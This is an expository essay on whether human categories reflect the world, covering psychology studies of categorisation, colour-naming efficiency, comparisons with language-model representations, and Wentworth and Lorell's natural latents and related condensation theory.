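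Coley and colleagues suggest that the students took this expectation from language. A name like "red oak" shows that red oaks are a kind of oak, whereas "oak" is a single word that seems to mark something important. Atran, Estin and colleagues give more weight to an assumption, perhaps evolved, that each kind of plant or animal has a hidden essence that causes its visible traits. On both explanations, the students didn't discover the divisions by looking at trees, so their agreement with the Itzaj is poor evidence that the categories are natural to the world. The Itzaj provide better evidence because they deal with the species every day.

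### Categories that follow theories and goals

Everything so far assumes that we already have a list of attributes. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin challenged this assumption in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Plums and lawnmowers share an unlimited number of attributes. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, for example, and both weigh less than 10,001. Similarity can explain why things belong in the same category only after something has determined which attributes count, and Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories do this. In their example, a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. We may classify the guest as drunk because that explains the behaviour, even though jumping into pools isn't on anyone's list of the attributes of drunk people.

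Rosch had already raised a similar doubt about her own work in *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978), where she reconsidered the attributes her students had listed. "Has a seat" makes sense only to someone who already knows what a chair is. A piano is "large" for furniture but small for a building, and "you eat on it" depends on knowing how people use tables. She concluded that a culture may define attributes in ways that make its existing categories look distinct. She still expected categories to change if they fit the world too poorly, but she no longer thought that attributes were a neutral starting point.

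Some categories don't follow the correlations at all. In 1983, Lawrence Barsalou studied what he called ad hoc categories, such as "things to save from a burning house", which people make up to serve a goal. Children, pets and photograph albums belong to that category but have little else in common. Yet people judged some members of ad hoc categories to be better examples than others, just as they do with birds or furniture.

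Psychologists had treated such judgements as evidence of how ordinary categories are built. *Family resemblances*, a 1975 paper by Rosch and Mervis, showed that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of rival categories. On this view, a robin is a typical bird because it is close to the average bird. Barsalou's results show that a category can have typical members even when it doesn't match any cluster in the world.

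Even "tree" doesn't fit the averaging account well. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees by how good an example of a tree each one was. Closeness to the average didn't determine either group's ratings. The experts rated tall trees higher and weedy ones lower, while the novices gave higher ratings to trees whose names they knew.

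Experts also differ among themselves. In a 1997 study, Medin and colleagues had three kinds of Chicago tree specialist sort trees into groups. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers sorted them by physical form, though they weighted particular features differently. Landscapers sorted them by use, for instance grouping trees that suit a city street.

Coley and colleagues told tree experts about two new diseases. One affected two similar trees, such as white birch and river birch, and the other affected two very different trees, such as a pine and a willow. They asked which disease was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. Taxonomists chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 86 per cent of the time and landscapers 71 per cent, but maintenance workers only 27 per cent. The maintenance workers often argued that birches catch diseases easily and that cities plant a lot of them, so the disease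 would have more chances to spread. In a similar task about mammals, Michigan students chose the dissimilar pair 96 per cent of the time and the Itzaj 35 per cent. The Itzaj also gave ecological reasons.

These results support Murphy and Medin's view that goals and theories affect which similarities people use. They don't show that people invent the similarities, since birches are related to one another and do stand close together along city streets. Medin and colleagues also found that the landscapers' groupings by use didn't carry over to their reasoning about shared properties, which depended more on genus, such as oak or birch. A person can evidently keep one classification for a job and another for prediction, much as Dupré's cook and botanist do.

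In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt and colleagues found a comparable gap between how people perceive objects and how they name them. They showed pictures of 60 household containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were alike, but their languages grouped them differently. One Chinese name covered everything English speakers called a jar and most of what they called a bottle. So a language's words are an unreliable guide to the similarities its speakers notice.

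### Regions in a space of similarities

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a way to combine the two accounts. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities that people can perceive or measure, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. The closer two points are, the more similar the things they represent. A concept is a region of the space.

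Most regions of a conceptual space would make strange concepts. Gärdenfors's criterion for a natural concept is that its region must be convex, meaning that if two points belong to the region, so does every point between them. A concept that covered green and orange but not the yellows between them would fail. The criterion also excludes "grue", because the colours grue covers before and after the chosen date don't form a single convex region of colour space.

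If each concept has one prototype and every point is assigned to the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex under ordinary straight-line distance. The points closer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex set. The region for $p$ is the overlap of these sets, one for each other prototype, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. A learner can therefore store a few prototypes and get natural concepts automatically.

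But convexity admits far too many concepts. If every boundary in colour space were moved a little to one side, the new regions could also be convex. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts*, respond that natural concepts are the regions a good designer would create when dividing up a similarity space. By their principles, there should be few enough concepts to remember, but enough to be informative. Each should have a prototype that represents its members well, prototypes of different concepts should be easy to tell apart, and people should be able to learn the whole system from a few examples.

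These principles can conflict, so a design has to balance them. Both the balance and the space itself depend on the designer's memory and senses. When Douven and Gärdenfors call a concept natural, they mean that it has, or could plausibly have, a role in human thinking. This is a weaker claim than saying that the concept corresponds to structure in the environment, though the two would be connected if distances in the space reflected real similarities.

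### Colour words as efficient compression

Colour is a good test of this approach because wavelengths of light vary continuously, with no boundary in the light itself between green and blue. Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal (2007) used records of how speakers of 110 languages without a long written tradition name 330 colour samples. They gave a language a higher score when colours with the same name were similar and colours with different names were different. Then they shifted all of the language's boundaries around the circle of hues by the same amount and scored it again. For most languages, the real boundaries scored higher than any shifted version.

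Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, turned this into a precise theory of communication. A speaker sees a colour and has a slightly imprecise impression of it, $M$, which is a spread of probability over neighbouring colours. The speaker chooses a word, $W$, and a listener uses it to work out the actual colour, $U$. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

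$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

Each $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing gives about another. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much the choice of word depends on the details of the impression. Three words that speakers use equally often and without overlap have a complexity of $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits, and six such words have about 2.6. The second term is accuracy, or how much the listener learns about the colour from the word. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

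Suppose splitting one word in two would add 0.50 bits of complexity and 0.45 bits of accuracy. The split is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above 0.50/0.45, or about 1.11. A word can't carry more information about the colour than it carries about the impression, so if $\beta$ is 1 or less, no vocabulary does better than a single word for everything.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies are close to the best possible on this measure. Changing $\beta$ alone produced artificial vocabularies similar to those of different languages. As $\beta$ rises, new categories appear at particular values, which suggests how a language might gain colour words over time. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same model to names for objects and animals, and reproduces parts of the order in which one anthropologist proposed that languages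 acquire animal terms. On this account, languages can divide up containers or colours differently and all be efficient, because they balance complexity and accuracy differently.

*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) describes a possible mechanism. Neural networks named colours to one another, and each generation of networks learned its words from the one before. The networks settled on efficient vocabularies resembling human ones. Neither communication nor learning across generations produced this result as clearly on its own.

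Efficiency explains why unrelated languages can divide colours in similar ways even though light has no boundaries where the words change. But the explanation depends on human eyes. The model measures accuracy using the distances people perceive between colours and an estimate of how often speakers need to mention each one. The most efficient colour vocabulary would be different for bees, which see ultraviolet. Agreement between observers can therefore come from shared senses and needs as well as from divisions in the world, and the colour studies alone can't separate these causes.

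### A different simplification for every maze

Words change slowly, but people also simplify a situation for a few seconds and then discard the result. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether they do this efficiently. Their theory gives every simplified version of a task, $c$, a value:

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c).$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for someone who believes the simplified version, and $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real situation. $C(c)$ is the number of causes and effects the person has to keep in mind. Someone who forgets about the couch while pulling a coffee table across the room has a simple plan but will fall over the couch.

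In the first experiment, 161 people guided a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze had its own arrangement of seven blocks that the dot had to go around. Participants lost one point for every move and, in the theory, one for every block they kept in mind. A block was therefore worth representing only if ignoring it would add more than one move. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each block. Across the 84 blocks, they reported noticeably more awareness of those the theory predicted they would keep in mind than of those it predicted they would ignore.

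People might simply remember whatever lies near their path, so the researchers designed mazes in which some blocks were far from the best path but still mattered in choosing it. Seventy-eight people solved these mazes and then had to pick which of two blocks had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy. It still helped predict their memory after the researchers controlled for the results of two groups who did no planning: 88 people who looked at the same patterns while doing something else, and 80 who followed a marked trail along another person's route. The effect also remained after the researchers accounted for ten other explanations, including distance from the path.

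To find the best simplification, the researchers' program tried every combination of blocks, 128 of them for a maze with seven blocks. People surely don't do that. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. A person imagines moving along a route, checks where it leads, and adds an object to the mental picture only when it turns out to matter. The paper's model plans well while representing only a small share of the objects.

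The maze experiment is the strongest evidence that some abstractions are conveniences. The same person keeps a block in mind for one goal and ignores it for another. But the experimenters built the mazes from separate blocks, which stay the same whatever the goal, and a block in the dot's path really does stop it. So the experiment shows how people select from parts that are already distinct, and is weaker evidence about where those parts come from.

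### How language models' categories compare

Researchers have applied several of these measures to language models. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic studies, including Rosch's, with the internal representations of more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they grouped the lists of numbers that represent the words using k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters whose members lie close to the cluster's average. They scored how well these clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

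The models' input layers scored about 0.45 on average, and the layer of each model that best matched people averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Even Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, did about as well as modern models. Simple patterns in how people use words therefore contain much of the structure of human categories.

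The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues tested whether a model's representation of "bird" was more similar to its representations of typical birds, such as "robin", than to those of less typical ones. For most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, although one version of BERT reached 0.38. The low correlations may partly reflect the test, since people seldom write "bird" exactly where they would write "robin", however typical robins are.

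Their main claim is that models compress more aggressively than people, while people keep finer distinctions. They score a set of categories by

$$I(X;C) + \beta \times \text{distortion},$$

where lower is better. The first term is the number of bits that a category reveals about which item it is: 3 bits for 48 items in eight equal groups. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' own clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

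This comparison favours the models because the distances come from each model's own representation, and k-means chooses clusters to make those distances small. Human categories would look inefficient on this measure even if people compressed well by their own standard of similarity. The result confirms that the two sets of categories differ, but not that people are less efficient.

Studies of the answers models give have found closer agreement with people than studies of how models represent single words. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgements in which models chose the odd one out of three objects. They could account for the judgements with 66 dimensions, which grouped objects much as people do. People could interpret many of these dimensions. Nathaniel Imel and Noga Zaslavsky (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash named colours much as English speakers do, while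 Meta's Llama 3.3 used a simpler but still efficient system. When models learned made-up colour words from one another over several generations, vocabularies that were random at first became more efficient and more like those of human languages.

None of this is strong evidence that human categories are natural to the world. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which already contains human categories. A model that groups robins with sparrows may have learned this from how people talk, as Coley's students learned about oaks. The experiment with made-up words reduces this problem because the models couldn't have read those words before, but they had read a great deal about colour.

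### What two differently built minds would share

Rosch's original account predicts that two minds will largely agree on categories if they can detect the same attributes. She noted in 1978 that a dog's world must include attributes of smell that people can't perceive. A dog and a person should agree where smells and appearances divide things in the same way, as they often do for species, and disagree where only one of them can sense the difference. In Anderson's model, two minds also need enough experience and a similar willingness to start new categories.

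If Murphy and Medin are right, two minds need similar explanations of what they observe, as well as similar senses, to form the same categories. A landscaper and a taxonomist see the same trees but sort them differently, so two networks trained on the same data with different goals might also form different categories. Barsalou's ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire, would be the least likely to recur, because people rarely need them outside a specific situation.

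On Gärdenfors's account, if one mind's space is a stretched or rotated version of another's, a convex region in one is still convex in the other. Bending the space can destroy convexity, so a concept that is natural for one mind could be split into scattered pieces for the other. Stretching preserves convexity but can change which prototype a point is closest to, so the two minds might still place their boundaries differently.

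Efficient compression predicts that minds with the same senses and needs but different values of $\beta$ should have coarser and finer versions of roughly the same system, differing mostly in when they split a category. Minds with different senses or needs may draw different boundaries altogether. Two minds should agree on short-lived simplifications, like those in the mazes, only when they have the same task and find the same things hard to keep in mind.

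A network trained on forest video, without text or human labels, would distinguish between these predictions better than a language model can. If it formed a category for oaks even when its training goal didn't depend on telling them from other trees, that would favour Rosch and Berlin. If it formed one only when the goal did depend on this, that would favour Murphy and Medin.

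## Can it be proved that different minds must share a concept?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, expects minds that deal with the same forest to form many of the same concepts, even if their senses and goals differ. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that small summaries capture most of what anyone could predict about a large system from a distance, and that a wide variety of minds converge on the same summaries. If he is right, many human concepts are natural to the world, and a neural network that learns about the world will have them too. He and David Lorell have proved that, under certain conditions, if one agent has a concept, any other agent's model must contain it.

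### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth's argument starts from the fact that little information travels far. When a mouse runs from a cat, the position of each of the cat's hairs slightly affects the surrounding air, but other disturbances swamp the effect before it reaches the mouse. The cat's position and direction have more lasting effects. So almost any nearby animal, whatever it wants, has a reason to track where the cat is but not where each hair is.

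The same thing happens when people whisper a yes-or-no message down a line. If each person gets it wrong one time in ten, the message carries about 0.53 bits after one step and less than 0.01 after ten. Only information that every step passes on almost perfectly survives a long chain. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" makes this precise for infinitely long chains.

He developed these ideas in a series of blog posts that mixed proofs with conjectures. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) sorted them into two main hypotheses. The Universality Hypothesis is that most minds, including those of people, animals and networks, learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that many separate parts of a system each contain.

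Chan and colleagues divide universality into four claims, which they illustrate with a rotating gear:

- Minds keep track of items from one small stock of facts. Some may track the gear's speed and others its temperature or mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.
- The stock is roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track any mixture $a\omega + bT$ of the speed $\omega$ and the temperature $T$, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. The claim is that minds use speed and temperature and almost never use arbitrary mixtures.
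- A general-purpose mind can learn any item in the stock once it becomes relevant. People who have never seen snow lack the concept, but they pick it up from a few examples.
- People and machine-learning systems are both among the minds that do this.

The gear's speed also illustrates redundancy, because someone could estimate it from any small patch of the gear, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. The same patch wouldn't reveal the velocity of a single atom on the far side. Wentworth thinks most information in the universe is like that atom's velocity and can't be recovered from far away, because things interact mainly with their neighbours and noise erases the details.

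Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. A mixture of speed and temperature is as redundant as either one, since both can be determined from any patch. The hypothesis therefore has to explain separately why minds would prefer the unmixed quantities.

### From shared predictions to a shared concept

Quine also pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still describe the world in completely different terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can still be sure that its concepts translate into those of another agent that makes the same predictions.

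They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probability model of the same observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In their main example, the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a closed container. Each model also has a latent, a variable that explains the observations without being one of them. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$.

The agents must agree on predictions. If $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models, then

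$$P[X_1,X_2\mid M^A]=P[X_1,X_2\mid M^B].$$

Each agent's latent must also satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it explains everything the two observations have to do with each other:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

Once you know $\Lambda$, you learn nothing more about one chunk of gas by examining the other. Temperature nearly satisfies this condition. If one chunk is moving fast, the gas is probably hot, so the other chunk is probably moving fast too. But if you already know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the other, because chaotic collisions have destroyed any more detailed correlation between them.

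Redundancy is a different condition. A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if someone could work it out from either observation alone:

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Temperature also comes close to this, since measuring either chunk gives almost the same precise estimate. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. If Bob's latent is a mediator, the two observations are independent once its value is fixed, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal. If they could still be either hot or cold, one would sometimes be hot while the other was cold, which is impossible. So only one value is left, and anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out $\Lambda'$.

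Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has a version with errors. Write $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $\Lambda'$ once you know $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell prove their results with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an algebraic proof of the same theorem. In algebraic form, the bound is

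$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right is the information that the observations still share once you know the mediator. Each of the other two terms is the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable when you know only one of the observations. If all three are small, the mediator nearly determines the redundant variable.

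Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is approximately redundant, because it is nearly always the same in both batches.

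They differ only when the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt for about 6 per cent of the possible values, where it is uncertain by up to one bit. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The theorem counts that error once for each batch, so it implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most $0 + 2\times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, well within the bound.

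The majority result is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias, and the majority accounts for less than one of those bits. Even when we know that heads were the majority in both batches, the first batch still helps us predict the number of heads in the second.

### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

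Now suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is then redundant, and because Bob's latent mediates, his determines hers. Alice knows this without knowing anything else about Bob's model. If she uses temperature, Bob might use the average energy of a molecule, or a huge list of numbers that includes many other things. Either way, his latent determines the temperature. If Bob's latent is also natural, Alice's determines his as well, so each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other.

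Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem is that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose the complete state of the first chunk of gas, $X_1$, as his latent. This counts as a mediator because once he knows $X_1$, nothing in the first chunk is left to vary with the second. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, she must be able to compute it from $X_1$ alone. Bob could also have chosen $X_2$, so she must be able to compute it from $X_2$ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent was already required to mediate, so it must be a natural latent.

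So we can prove that two minds share a concept, at least in the sense that one mind's model contains enough information to fix the value of the other's concept. Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use the result to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. If the old theory's concept is a natural latent over some observations, any new theory that makes the same predictions about those observations and fully explains how they are connected must still determine that concept.

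The theorems leave open whether a mind will use natural latents as its concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect this. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system that can pass along only limited information might learn to pass along just the latent. A natural latent also contains all the redundant information, so a system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail would benefit from tracking the latent.

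### Testing the premises

Often there is no natural latent. Suppose it rains in each of two neighbouring towns on half of all days, and the towns have the same weather nine days out of ten. Alice thinks that rain starts in the eastern town and usually spreads west, while Bob thinks it starts in the western town and usually spreads east, but their predictions are identical. Alice's latent is rain in the east and Bob's is rain in the west, and each mediates perfectly. But the two latents differ on one day in ten, and knowing Bob's still leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's.

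Choosing a different concept would not fix this. Either kind of weather in one town can occur with either kind in the other, so nothing informative can be worked out with certainty from one town alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the observations always agree about some quantity and are independent once you know it. They expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

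The coin's bias shows why approximate cases are difficult. If Carol states it to three decimal places, a batch of flips can't determine it, so redundancy fails. If she states it very roughly, it no longer explains everything the batches share, so mediation fails. A looser definition allows "stochastic" natural latents, which the observations don't have to determine completely. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also one that the observations do determine. In an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in that proof and say the problem is still open.

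The agents must also make the same predictions. According to a comment in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the theorems don't always hold if the predictions agree only approximately, although a version based on computer programs still holds. This matters for neural networks because two separately trained networks never agree exactly.

People's predictions change too, and their concepts may change as a result. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also looks for a mathematical account of why independent minds reach similar concepts. It describes how Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before recognising them as one object. Someone who believes they are two objects will make different predictions about where they appear, so the theorems give no reason to expect that person to have the concept of Venus.

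Another premise is that the agents divide their observations in the same way. Chan and colleagues consider two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the observations are the two positions, the side is redundant, because you can tell it from either position. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. You can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant and the natural latent is lost, even though the physical situation is the same.

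Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions. Things mainly affect what is near them, so it makes no sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. This answer works well for gases and gears, but less well for the two particles, since a centre of mass is a sensible variable, or for text, where words, sentences and topics are all reasonable units.

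The last difficulty is the most relevant to interpretability. A latent is a variable in a probability model, and the theorems don't connect it to any particular part of a network. Chan and colleagues note that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes information. A good cipher keeps all the information in a message, since each coded message comes from only one original, but nobody can use it without the key. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's through a translation that is too hard to compute. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said the problem had become the main focus of his work.

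We can still connect the theorems to networks. Suppose a network reads $X_1$ and predicts $X_2$, and all the information it uses has to pass through one layer. If its predictions are perfect, that layer's activation is a mediator, because nothing else in $X_1$ could improve the prediction. The first theorem then implies that the activation determines every variable that is redundant between $X_1$ and $X_2$, including every natural latent that connects them.

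But "contains" here means only that some decoder, possibly a very complicated one, could recover the latent from the activation. Suppose Alice and Bob each see two photographs of the same coloured shape, such as a blue triangle, that differ only in unrelated camera noise. The natural latent is the combination of colour and shape. With three colours and three shapes, it has nine possible values. Alice might store colour and shape separately, using six directions, while Bob stores nine templates. Under the theorems, these are the same latent because each determines the other. The theorems give no reason to prefer Alice's six directions to Bob's nine, and Bob's network can satisfy them without computing "blue" separately anywhere. So even if they show that a latent is natural to the world, they can't show that a feature is natural to the network.

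Chan and colleagues made other criticisms in 2023, and the 2025 theorems address some of them. One objection was that Wentworth's results applied to infinite distances, although most useful concepts matter only at moderate ones. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not in another galaxy. Chan and colleagues also wanted full proofs. The 2025 theorems have proofs and apply to any two observations, near or far. But they still don't show that natural abstractions form a discrete set, that these abstractions are small compared with the systems they summarise, or that training or evolution will lead minds to use them. The theorems therefore give only limited support to the full hypothesis.

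### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that represents everything its observations share. A mind has many concepts, some that apply widely and others that apply to only a few things. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Sam Eisenstat developed a theory of how such a collection should be organised.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant label, and the goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If every notebook repeats the same background material, the clerk has to fetch several copies of it for a visitor with several questions. Putting everything in one notebook means fetching all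 of it for even a simple question. The clerks fetch the least text when shared information has its own notebook, labelled with exactly the questions that need it.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Then each of three words is chosen at random from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog" or "hammer" and "saw". The topic is one bit, and each word adds one more.

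| How the information is filed | Bits read to answer about words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each whole word separately | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| The topic under all three words, then one bit for each word | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The topic under words 2 and 3 only | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Together, the two words contain only 3 bits of information, so the second arrangement is the best possible. In the third, word 1 has to include its own copy of the topic, so the reader must read both that copy and the shared one.

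In general, let $\Lambda_B$ be the concept filed under a set of observations $B$. The cost of a question about the set $A$ is

$$\sum_{B\,\cap\,A\,\neq\,\varnothing} H(\Lambda_B \mid \text{concepts filed under larger sets containing } B)\;\ge\; H(X_A).$$

The sum includes every concept whose set overlaps with $A$, and the right-hand side is the total information in the observations asked about. A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every possible question. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same observations are both perfect, the combined information filed under any set and all larger sets containing it is the same in both. He also proved an approximate version for nearly perfect condensations.

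*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that natural latents are a special case of condensation. A natural latent is equivalent to a condensation that consists of one concept that applies to every observation, plus the details of each observation. Condensation can also handle richer structure. In the paper's example, 36 points on a plane form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A good condensation has a concept for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group.

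The theory can sometimes separate colour from shape, which the theorems about natural latents can't do. Whether it does depends on what else is observed. If every observation shows both, condensation treats them as one concept. But if the observations also include paint samples, which have a colour but no particular shape, and shadows, which have a shape but no colour, a good condensation treats them as two concepts, because colour and shape then apply to different sets of observations.

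Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose Alice flips two fair coins and writes down whether they matched. Any two of these three facts are independent, so no pair shares any information, but any two determine the third. If the facts are filed separately, answering a visitor who asks for all three takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2. No other arrangement is perfect for every question either. Demski also points out that the theory leaves out the computation needed to get answers from the notebooks, so it doesn't solve the problem of encoding.

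In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) describes cases where two good descriptions should agree only loosely. In one, a walker takes random steps to the left or right. One person might describe the walk at several levels of detail by recording the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at slightly different times. Eisenstat expects that a few of one person's records will usually be enough to work out any one of the other's, but that the records won't match one for one. He thinks pictures may raise the same problem. The overall shape of a tree and the shapes of its branches are distinct concepts only if the tree is much larger than its branches.

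In cases like the random walk, the walk is real but its exact division into parts is a convention. Similarly, two networks could learn the same structure without sharing a single feature. Kirchner has applied Eisenstat's cost measure to features from small language models, but he has not yet tested the theory's main prediction, that two good sets of features agree.

Both theories take the initial observations, or the questions about them, as given. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes them as trying to show that agents who agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share more abstract concepts. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, puts the dependence on questions into the definition of a good abstraction. To score a summary $a$, one imagines a system $m(a)$ that matches the summary but is otherwise as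 random as possible, and compares its answers with those of the real system $p$:

$$\text{leakiness}(a)=\sum_Q P(Q)\; D\big[\,Q(p)\,\big\|\,Q(m(a))\,\big].$$

Here $P(Q)$ is how often someone asks the question $Q$, and $D$ measures how different the two answers are. A frictionless plane is a good abstraction for someone asking how fast a block will slide, but a bad one for someone asking how warm the block will get. Millidge still expects some abstractions to work well for many different questions, and calls these natural. So Millidge and Wentworth disagree mainly about how much different minds' questions have in common.

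### The worlds of other animals

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought that different species share very few concepts. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he argued that each animal lives in its own perceived world, or Umwelt, made up of the things it can sense and act on. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a plant until she smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin. She then lets go, and if she lands on something warm, she looks for a bare patch of skin and starts to feed. She perceives almost nothing else about the mammal or the forest.

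Uexküll also described how several creatures would encounter the same oak tree. A forester sees timber, a fox has a den among the roots, an owl shelters in the branches, and beetles lay eggs in the bark. On this view, it would be surprising if they all shared the concept of an oak.

The theorems are consistent with this because they apply only to agents that predict and explain the same observations, and Uexküll argues that most animals have no reason to do so. Smell and warmth tend to occur together because mammals cause both. An agent that modelled how they were connected would need a latent that roughly represents "a mammal is here", and would then share roughly that concept with human zoologists. But the tick doesn't need such a model, because she can respond to the smell and then to the warmth without representing why one follows the other.

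Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, makes a similar objection to Wentworth. He argues that two systems that share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike. He says they may need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. They may also need similar surroundings, since someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one, as well as similar constraints and pressures, and similar goals. If the hypothesis holds only for systems that are alike in all these ways, he says, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

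He illustrates constraints and goals with a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. At the end of each round, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The grid then resets to a random arrangement.

A program with plenty of memory could play perfectly by using a separate rule for each of the 36 positions. If training penalised long programs, it would probably produce one that used "top half" and "bottom half" instead. So the same world and goal can lead to different abstractions when the constraints differ. A second player might have the same constraints but a different goal, such as making the outer ring white and the inner 4-by-4 square black. Harwood expects this player to form the concepts "ring" and "inner square", and to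 have no need for halves.

The example is convincing about goals, but the game is an unusual environment. If the starting pixels are random and unrelated, none carries information about another, so the only natural latent is a trivial one that never varies. A reader pointed out in a comment on Harwood's essay that the concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule. The theorems don't predict that a player with a different rule will have that concept.

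The result changes if we add a third system that sees only finished grids and doesn't know which of the two players produced each one. If both play perfectly, their grids differ in 18 of the 36 pixels. Any one of those 18 reveals who was playing, which determines the colours of the other 17. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over those pixels. Whatever its goal, any observer that correctly models how those 18 pixels vary together must have a latent that determines the player's identity.

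### Is there still a claim that could fail?

Wentworth replied to Harwood that the hypothesis requires systems to have mostly the same environment, but not the same senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He expects systems with very different senses to need greater ability before they converge. He also says systems don't need similar goals or constraints, as long as these reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire those abilities.

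He reasons that a system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating the world in atomic detail, but this might take exponentially more computing power or data. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. In his words, reasoning that is "both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions". He adds that each environment has a specific, discrete set of these abstractions. Weaker or more specialised systems will use only some of them, and which ones may well depend on the systems' senses and goals.

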